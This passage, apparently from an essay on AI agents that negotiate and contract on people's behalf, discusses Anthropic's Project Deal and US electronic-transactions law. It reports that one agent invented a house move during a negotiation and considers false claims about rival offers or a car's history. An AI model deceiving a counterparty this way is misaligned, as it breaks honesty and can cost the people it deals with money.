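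Project Deal shows why such norms would have to cover more than spending limits. The agent that invented a house move cost nobody any money, but a false claim about a rival offer or a car's history could. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. Anthropic therefore went a little too far when it wrote in its account of the project that the policy and legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". But the act doesn't set rules for how hard an agent must press for its owner or what it may tell the other side.
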